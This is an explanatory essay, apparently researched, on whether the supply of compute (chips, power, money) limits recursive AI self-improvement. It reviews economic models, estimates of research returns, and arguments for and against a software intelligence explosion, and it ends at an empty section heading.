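# Compute as a limit on AI self-improvement: chips, electricity, money, and whether AI can expand its own supply

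## What AI self-improvement consumes, and where compute comes from

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve their successors, which then do the same. This requires researchers, human or artificial, and compute, which is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI. Specialised chips in data centres supply it. AI systems already do much of the research. Whether this speeds up progress depends partly on how much compute the research uses, how quickly the supply can grow, and who pays for it.

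The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

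A designer with a promising idea still needs a machine to test it on, and most ideas fail when tested. The argument leaves this out by treating design as something a mind does alone. Good half-conceded the point, since he expected engineers to find the right settings for an ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, using experiment as well as theory. He also expected the cost to be very high. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, and even that sum "might be difficult to obtain without first building the machine".

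In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute the word "unquestionably". In their models, the explosion can fail to happen if good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or if the process runs short of an input that intelligence cannot replace. Compute is a leading candidate for such an input.

### Training, experiments and inference

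AI developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute is the calculations that produce one finished model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas before the final training run, such as by trying a new design at small scale or checking that an improvement holds in a larger model. Inference compute is used to run trained models, including models that work as researchers.

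Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. About 90 per cent went on experiments and other exploratory work. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development that year at about $5 billion, with another $1.8 billion for inference. It estimated that the final runs cost roughly $500 million in total. For GPT-4.5, it based its estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 processors running for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour.

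That 90 per cent was calculated by subtraction, so it also includes some work that is not strictly experimental, such as generating artificial training data. The totals are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when figures for the last quarter of the year were still projections.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided a check, because they had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of final runs at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, far less than OpenAI, so the pattern does not seem to be limited to the largest companies. However, experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging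 and idle periods between tests, so their share of the calculations performed would be lower than their share of spending.

The 2024 split is also becoming outdated. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Inference has also become an input to research. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The company did not give the share itself, but it must have started at 1 per cent or less to grow that much. This growth matters because chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time.

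### Doing more with the same chips

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Algorithmic efficiency in training doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the compute. Capability can be measured, for instance, by a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

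Suppose a certain level of capability takes 100 units of compute this year, and next year, with better methods, it takes 25. Efficiency has risen fourfold. If the developer also doubles its training run from 100 units to 200, effective compute rises from 100 to 800, because the new run achieves what 800 units would have achieved with the old methods.

The rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, but would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. He thinks much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some improvements also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. For these improvements, one can't simply multiply efficiency and compute as if they were separate factors, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips may never get their full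 benefit.

### Cooks and ovens

Much of the argument over compute depends on two measures that economists use for any kind of production. One is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If a bakery with 1 per cent more cooks makes half a per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to cooks is 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If the bakery keeps hiring cooks but never buys another oven, the new cooks help for a while by loading the ovens faster, burning fewer loaves and keeping the ovens going through the night. After that, extra cooks add little, because bread needs time in an oven and the ovens are full. The elasticity in this bakery is below one, so the scarcer input, ovens, limits output. In a café, extra cooks can make salads and sandwiches when the ovens are full, so the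 elasticity may be above one, and adding cooks continues to increase the number of meals.

AI research requires both researchers and chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, lay out the arguments for and against the idea that more research labour can replace compute. It might, since researchers with time to think can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But extra researchers might achieve little without more chips, because sooner or later someone has to test an idea at a scale that uses a lot of compute. AI makes the question pressing because it can increase research labour much faster than anyone can increase the supply of chips.

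### From chip design to the power grid

New compute begins with a chip design. Engineers test the design in simulation and on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that let them try out a circuit before manufacture. The design stage ends at tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. This stage generally takes years for a new leading-edge processor, but a company that orders more of an existing chip skips it.

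A factory then builds the circuits on discs of silicon, a step called wafer fabrication. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC generally does this for the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that the processor wafers go through the factory about 12 weeks before the finished chip is sold. ECIA, an association of electronic component companies, gives an average of 12 weeks for chips in general and more than six months for complicated ones.

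A processor is of little use without memory that can keep up. High-bandwidth memory is stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly, and advanced packaging is the factory step that joins the two into one unit. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks between these steps and the sale. That period overlaps with the 12 weeks for the wafers, so the two can't be added together. ECIA gives a similar figure of four to eight weeks for final assembly and testing.

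Technicians then mount the chips in servers and wire the servers into a cluster. In one case, this took four months for the drug company Eli Lilly's cluster of just over 1,000 NVIDIA processors, according to NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The cluster is small by AI developers' standards, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, had reason to pick a quick example.

Servers also need a building and electricity, which take longer to arrange. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel broke down Google's planned $180 billion of capital spending. A large part was paying for data-centre construction for 2027, about a year ahead, and another part for deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029, two to three years ahead. These dates show when a company has to commit its money, which is only a rough guide to how long the work takes. The wait for a grid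 connection varies by location, and a company that finds it too long can generate its own electricity if it has reserved the turbines.

These durations assume that existing factories have room for the order. If they don't, someone has to build a new one. That takes about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, from permits and design to the first wafers, according to figures reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. A chip can pass through an existing production line in a few months, but a new line or a new power supply takes years. If AI research sped up sharply over half a year, it would have to use chips that companies had already installed or ordered.

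### The loops that could speed things up

AI can contribute to its own progress by several routes, and they run at very different speeds.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next systems more capable of finding further improvements. A turn of the loop can be quick because it needs no new chips. There are already signs of this loop. OpenAI says that its GPT‑5.6 Sol model autonomously made several of the improvements that let the company get more work out of the same hardware. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen over the past year at twice their earlier pace, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

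Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that estimate but is not persuaded by it. He points to a test in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and did badly, largely because they kept following approaches that had plainly failed. His objection is about the agents' judgement, but poor judgement also wastes compute, because a fruitless experiment uses as much chip time as a useful one.

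The important question for Cunningham and colleagues is whether AI progress can get faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The test is an elasticity: growth speeds up if a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency leads researchers to make more than 1 per cent more improvement in the following period, and gradually slows if the increase in improvement is less than 1 per cent. A self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is a software intelligence explosion.

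The chip-design loop is slower. AI helps engineers design chips that do more calculations per wafer or per watt, and developers use those chips to train better AI. Each new design has to go through tape-out, fabrication and packaging, and then the new chips have to replace or join a large stock of old ones.

In the income loop, AI earns money, the money buys more chips and eventually more factories, and the added compute produces AI that earns more. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen within a single company or across a whole economy, and that it is clearly happening now at company scale. They expect the economy-wide version to be slower than the software loop. So far, investors have supplied more of AI developers' budgets than customers have, so the loop has depended largely on expected future income. Good worried about having to raise the money before the machine existed,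 but this has so far been less of an obstacle than he feared.

### Four views of the limit

Some researchers expect compute to limit self-improvement. Testing new ideas requires scarce chips, so a growing number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same machines.

Others think better software can make up for a fixed supply of chips. More capable AI researchers would learn more from each experiment, and every gain in efficiency would allow more research on the same hardware.

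Other optimists expect AI to increase the supply of compute by designing better chips, speeding up the construction of factories and power plants, and earning the money to pay for them.

Others look for the limit in society's willingness to pay. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Investors and customers may stop paying, or the places that host data centres may refuse more, well before engineers run out of ways to build them.

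## The case that compute will hold self-improvement back

People who expect compute to hold AI back mostly accept that AI systems already do useful research, but they doubt that progress can keep speeding up when research labour becomes abundant and experiments stay expensive. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, made this case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, arguing that research labour and experiments are complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other.

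People who think compute will hold self-improvement back rely mostly on historical evidence. Besiroglu said that conventional software has improved by about 30 per cent a year, close to the rate at which chips improved. AI software kept a similar pace until the deep-learning era, then sped up at the same time as spending on compute. New algorithms also tend to come from companies with many chips rather than universities, which have few. Many of the big inventions were ways to use more hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets developers use many processors in parallel.

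Erdil and Matthew Barnett also observe in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, each at roughly three- to fourfold a year. They concede that this pattern can't show how much researchers need the experiments. Companies that buy the most chips also hire many of the best researchers, so the same pattern could appear if talent caused most of the progress.

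The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that OpenAI had once beaten Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that either complement can be the scarce one, so a company with plenty of chips and poor judgement will also do badly. His answer is fair, but it means that comparing companies won't show whether compute is the limit. A real test would give a company far more researchers and the same chips. Besiroglu said that such uneven increases rarely happen, and he called the available data "really quite poor".

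### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function. The version below comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a critique of the bottleneck argument by a research organisation that is more optimistic about software:

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

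Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Y, K and L are scaled to equal 1 today, so Y = 6 means progress six times as fast as now.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), depends only on ρ. In this formula, the value of a little more labour relative to a little more compute is ((1 − α)/α) · (K/L)^(1−ρ), so a 1 per cent rise in compute per researcher raises the relative value of labour by (1 − ρ) per cent. Economists define σ as the percentage change in K/L that goes with a 1 per cent change in this relative value, so σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below one and the scarcer input holds output back.

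Now suppose that compute and labour have equal weights, so α = 0.5, and that ρ = −0.4. With compute fixed at K = 1, the formula becomes:

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

The exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks as labour grows. With ten times the labour, L^(−0.4) is about 0.40, the bracket comes to 0.70, and Y is 2.4. With a thousand times the labour, L^(−0.4) is about 0.06 and Y is 4.9. With unlimited labour, the term vanishes and Y is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Progress could therefore become at most about six times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a company ran.

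If ρ is −0.2, the same steps give a ceiling of 0.5^(−5), or 32. The next table gives the pace of progress for several values of ρ, assuming equal weights and today's compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

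The ceilings are far apart, but the figures for ten times the labour range only from 2.4 to 3.2. A company that had multiplied its research labour tenfold would struggle to tell from its progress which row applied to it. Early acceleration, whether strong or modest, would therefore be only weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the weight α. With ρ at −0.4, it is about 20 if α is 0.3 and about 2.4 if α is 0.7. Nobody knows the right weight for AI research, and 0.5 is a convenient assumption.

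### From factories to AI research

The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 estimate that Erdil and Barnett cite, in which the economists Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Solving 0.7 = 1/(1 − ρ) gives ρ = −0.43, which Forethought rounds to −0.4. Without the rounding, the ceiling is 5.

Erdil and Barnett said that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought could not work out where the tenfold figure came from and offered the sixfold speed limit as a reconstruction. But the tenfold figure is a total gain, while the sixfold limit applies to the rate of progress. Unless new ideas became harder to find along the way, progress at six times today's pace would bring six years' worth of software improvements in one year, which many people would call an explosion.

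The main difficulty is that factories aren't much like AI laboratories. Forethought points out that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while a forecast about automated research depends on the formula holding when labour grows thousands or millions of times. The estimates also count workers but don't allow for them becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around the input they have most of. A laboratory can also run its experiments with less compute as its algorithms improve.

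The narrow range of the data makes the estimate unreliable, but it gives no reason to think the true value is higher rather than lower. The objection about cleverer workers does favour a higher value, at least where better judgement can make an experiment unnecessary. Economists' estimates for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly, but their results were inconclusive.

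Erdil and Barnett were also cautious about the elasticity. They offered manufacturing as one example of how strongly inputs can depend on each other, but said they knew of no good estimate for AI and did not rule out a value of one or more. In Epoch AI's article, they argued that if complements are common in the rest of the economy, one should start by assuming that an acceleration from software alone is unlikely, until there is evidence that AI research is different.

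Patel offered some evidence of that kind. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute, and they said about a third as much as usual. The formula, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, gives about a ninth. Erdil gave the survey little weight because the question was about a single researcher's compute. A researcher who loses compute can still use discoveries made by colleagues who have more, but there would be no such colleagues if the whole industry lost compute.

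### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Even if researchers find better algorithms quickly, many of those algorithms may help little without more training compute.

Earlier research estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small transformer, undid its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features improved efficiency less than twofold.

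Together, the improvements they tested, including the move to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers had not tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

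To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and when they extended the trend to 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain.

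Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. This change also matters more in large runs. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings of efficiency, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total.

On this account, a developer that had stayed at small scale would have missed most of the decade's progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 calculations per training run, which is tiny by current standards, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. A laboratory that can run only small tests may also discard inventions that do little at small scale but would work very well in a large run. Automated researchers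 on a fixed stock of chips would have the same problem.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the researchers extended the trend to a training run of about 10^22 calculations. A small error in the slope would change the figure a great deal. The broad conclusion is less sensitive to such an error, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the difference in slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller. But the study stops at 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length, and those methods may not depend on scale in the same way.

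Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show what scale dependence could do to self-improvement. Forecasters usually assume that capability, C, tracks effective compute, A · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms can then raise capability indefinitely on the same chips. The toy model is an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T = 100 and A = 50, capability is 50 · 100 = 5,000. If researchers double A to 100, capability doubles to 10,000. If they double A again to 200, capability stays at 10,000, because the smaller of 200 and 100 is still 100. The usual formula would have given 20,000. Capability is now T², and only more compute will raise it. If the developer then doubles T to 200, capability rises to 40,000, partly because the improved algorithms now have enough compute to work with.

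This is a problem for the usual measure of algorithmic progress, which divides capability by compute. In the toy model, that ratio equals the smaller of A and T, so whenever algorithms are ahead of compute, the measured progress reflects only compute growth. A forecaster who saw measured efficiency triple every year and projected that trend onto a fixed stock of chips could be badly wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget when the next year's budget would be several times larger. If compute stopped growing, or an AI system had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips, researchers or the system could look for methods that work well in small runs. The inventions Besiroglu listed fit this reply as well as they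 fit his own argument.

University research provides some evidence against the reply. Universities have always had small budgets, and so had every reason to look for methods that work at small scale, yet gains at that scale came to less than a hundredfold in eleven years. This isn't decisive, because most of the money went to companies whose budgets were growing, which gave them less reason to look for such methods. A large AI workforce devoted to small-scale methods would be a much more serious attempt.

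### Ideas that get harder to find

Even a laboratory with enough chips may find that each improvement takes more work than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a model from growth economics to describe this:

g = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here g is the growth rate of efficiency A, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. A larger λ means that extra effort brings more progress at any given moment. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then research effort is c · A, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. Substituting this gives:

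g = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if the ratio r = λ/β is above one.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the gain from each change. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above one. The central estimates for four other areas of software, including computer vision, were above one, but each used a single data point on progress. Estimates for the whole US economy are far lower, about 0.25 to 0.32.

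Software research therefore seems to be close to the dividing line, so even a small shortage of something else could prevent an explosion. The model assumes that progress needs only research effort. If it also needs experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they use, the case for an explosion is weaker than it would appear from r alone. The chess estimate measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran, so it is at least partly an estimate of the returns to experiments, and a company with fixed compute can't freely run more of them.

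Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, raises a less mathematical version of the worry in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He says an explosion requires AI to keep producing better successors, each step to bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. He expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks friction will prevent these conditions from being met. As companies add agents and compute, he expects more of the work to be repetition and waste. He predicts rapid progress that looks closer to linear than exponential.

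Lambert's main example of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent with some processors can run experiments until a model's error on a test falls. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people, and the best human researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert also appeals to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen cited a long decline in patents per person, which is weak evidence about AI.

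Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that provides better evidence. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of their experiments. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. This fits Lambert's expectation, although the agents' results come from a single run on a single task.

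### How much stronger the loop would have to be

Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for early and accurate forecasts about solar power, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He builds on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so his estimate depends on it.

Suppose a new AI model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The self-improvement loop sustains itself if the extra research done with that model's help raises the next model's score by more than one further point.

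In past models, each additional point has taken about 15 per cent more effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage as research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, 9 per cent per point gives roughly that fourfold gain. On these numbers, the loop would need to be stronger, but by less than a factor of two.

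Naam's shortfall is much larger. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak and the model's other numbers stay the same, each point raises research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Over 16 points, AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times as productive.

A low figure is quite believable. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and help with engineering speeds up only part of the research process. Naam's later work, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives another reason for a low figure. It compares the length of task that AI handles in practice with the length that benchmarks suggest, measured by how long a person would take. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. If benchmark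 scores overstate usefulness this much, an extra point on an index may add little to real research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that running many agents in parallel would make up the difference.

The estimate could still change easily, because the other numbers in the model are uncertain too. Anson Ho guesses that efficiency rises tenfold a year. If so, and if research inputs only triple, each increase in research effort brings about twice as much efficiency as the model assumes. The threshold then falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent figure would already be enough. Scale dependence would have the opposite effect. The model treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, so if many algorithms need larger training runs to be useful, the loop on a fixed stock of chips is weaker than the calculation implies.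 Research inputs may also be growing faster than the model assumes, now that OpenAI has sharply increased its internal use of AI for coding, and that would lower the return on each unit of effort.

Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are badly needed. His September article argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but it predates METR's November estimate, discussed by Salvaggio, that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Anthropic's compute was not constant over that period, so even a real doubling would not show how the self-improvement loop would run on a fixed stock of chips.

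## The case that better software can outrun a fixed supply of chips

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, considers scarce compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but he argues in a Forethought research note that there is a good chance it won't slow an explosion until the late stages. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued that once AI can do all the work of AI research, software progress could keep speeding up without new chips. He and Thomas Houlden then estimated how fast and how far that progress might go. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also takes such an explosion seriously, and much of its forecast depends on AI developing better research judgement than any human.

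### The return to software research

Eth and Davidson's argument depends heavily on the return to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. For example, if doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2. Epoch AI estimated the same quantity from chess programs.

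Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r is 1, that factor is 2, so the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, the factor is 1.41, so the next doubling takes 1.41/2, or 71 per cent, as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the factor is 4 and the next doubling takes twice as long.

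The table below shows the time each doubling takes in months, assuming that the first takes a year.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 43 | 20.6 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 1.2, progress is self-sustaining, but the early years wouldn't look much like an explosion. The first five doublings would take four years, compared with five at a constant pace. The starting pace matters at least as much as r. If automated research cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table would shrink twelvefold. A thousandfold gain would then take about six months with r at 1.2, and less than two years with r at 0.83, even though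 progress would be slowing throughout.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the rate at which efficiency has been doubling by the rate at which research inputs have been doubling. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of software and got values between 1 and 4. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these with Tadepalli's own estimate, which relies mainly on the falling cost of running models.

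| Estimate | Central value | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none | 1 to 4 | several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | computer vision |
| Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | mainly the cost of running language models |

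Some of these values may be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho says earlier estimates assumed efficiency triples each year, but he now guesses that it rises tenfold. Tripling is 1.6 doublings a year and a tenfold rise is 3.3, so this change alone would roughly double r.

Correcting for compute instead lowers the estimate of r, because dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone credits researchers with progress that their growing stock of chips helped to produce. Ho and Whitfill make this correction using figures from AI companies. In their data, efficiency grows about threefold a year, research compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold, or 1.6, 1.9 and 1.2 doublings. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research and staff one-third, the combined input doubles about 1.7 times a year, and r is just under 1.

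If the supply of chips then stops growing, only labour can increase, and because labour has a third of the weight, the effective return falls to about 0.3. Even if efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, the effective return is only about 0.7. On these figures, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out unless better software can also increase the number of experiments.

### Cheaper experiments

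Davidson thinks better software can outrun a fixed supply of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, provided that the models it tests are no more capable than before. If this is right, it removes the ceiling that a fixed supply of chips would impose. Each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of artificial researchers and the number of experiments they can run, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other. The full return, r, then applies rather than a third of it, which in Ho and Whitfill's calculation means a return close to 1 instead of 0.3.

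A sceptic could say that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, such as those that use 1 per cent of a company's compute, and that better algorithms don't let the company run more of them. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. If they had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

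This is good evidence that experiments don't have to use a constant share of frontier compute. It is weaker evidence about what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, because experiments over those ten years could still grow enormously in absolute size while shrinking relative to the largest runs.

Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so the absolute size of runs matters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses their results to estimate how much past progress would have been made with fixed compute. With the actual growth in training runs, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 calculations per run, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling roughly every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from one invention, the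 transformer. If r falls in proportion to the rate of doubling, a value of 1.2 becomes about 0.65.

Even this may understate the problem, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a large model for each piece of text, as a twofold gain at any scale. Later studies put its advantage at 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs and found that it grows with compute.

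Forethought also describes how scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may allow researchers to find algorithms that earlier researchers could not have found. A company that began automated research with many more chips might therefore have more left to discover, and past progress would be a poor guide to how much. This is a reason to be less certain about the slowdown, but no one has measured the effect yet.

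### Smaller experiments and better judgement

AI researchers might also save compute by testing an idea in several small models and extrapolating the trend to a large one. But small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Testing at several sizes should catch some of these, because their advantage would shrink as the models grew. Each run must still be large enough to reveal a trend, so compute would remain a limit, but a looser one.

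Better judgement has a similar effect, because more capable researchers would design more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer, which Davidson cites, was six times faster.

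If the eight researchers are right, a company whose employees were all as good as its current best would already exceed the ceiling of 5.7 from the manufacturing estimate, even though that ceiling is supposed to hold for any number of superintelligent machines. But these are eight guesses, and star researchers may owe some of their results to having more chips. Better judgement also stops saving compute once a company has no wasted runs left to avoid.

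### Factories, and other ways to organise research

Davidson's objections to using factory data make it hard to trust a ceiling of six, but they don't show that there is no ceiling. The objection that comes closest to showing this is that companies eventually reorganise production to make better use of extra workers. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why ρ is close to 0 in the long run, and at 0 the ceiling disappears.

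Factories need years or decades to reorganise their work. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could do it in days or weeks. But it can be hard to tell which way of working is best without trying it, and for AI research that means running experiments.

He also argues that the ceiling holds only if compute blocks every route to better AI. Companies could improve training data, build better tools around existing models, or learn more from small tests, and they would choose whichever route needed the fewest chips. Ho, who is more sceptical overall, accepts that an explosion might conceivably come from building better training tasks alone. But making and testing these tasks also takes compute, and nobody has measured how much.

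### Is compute or labour scarcer today?

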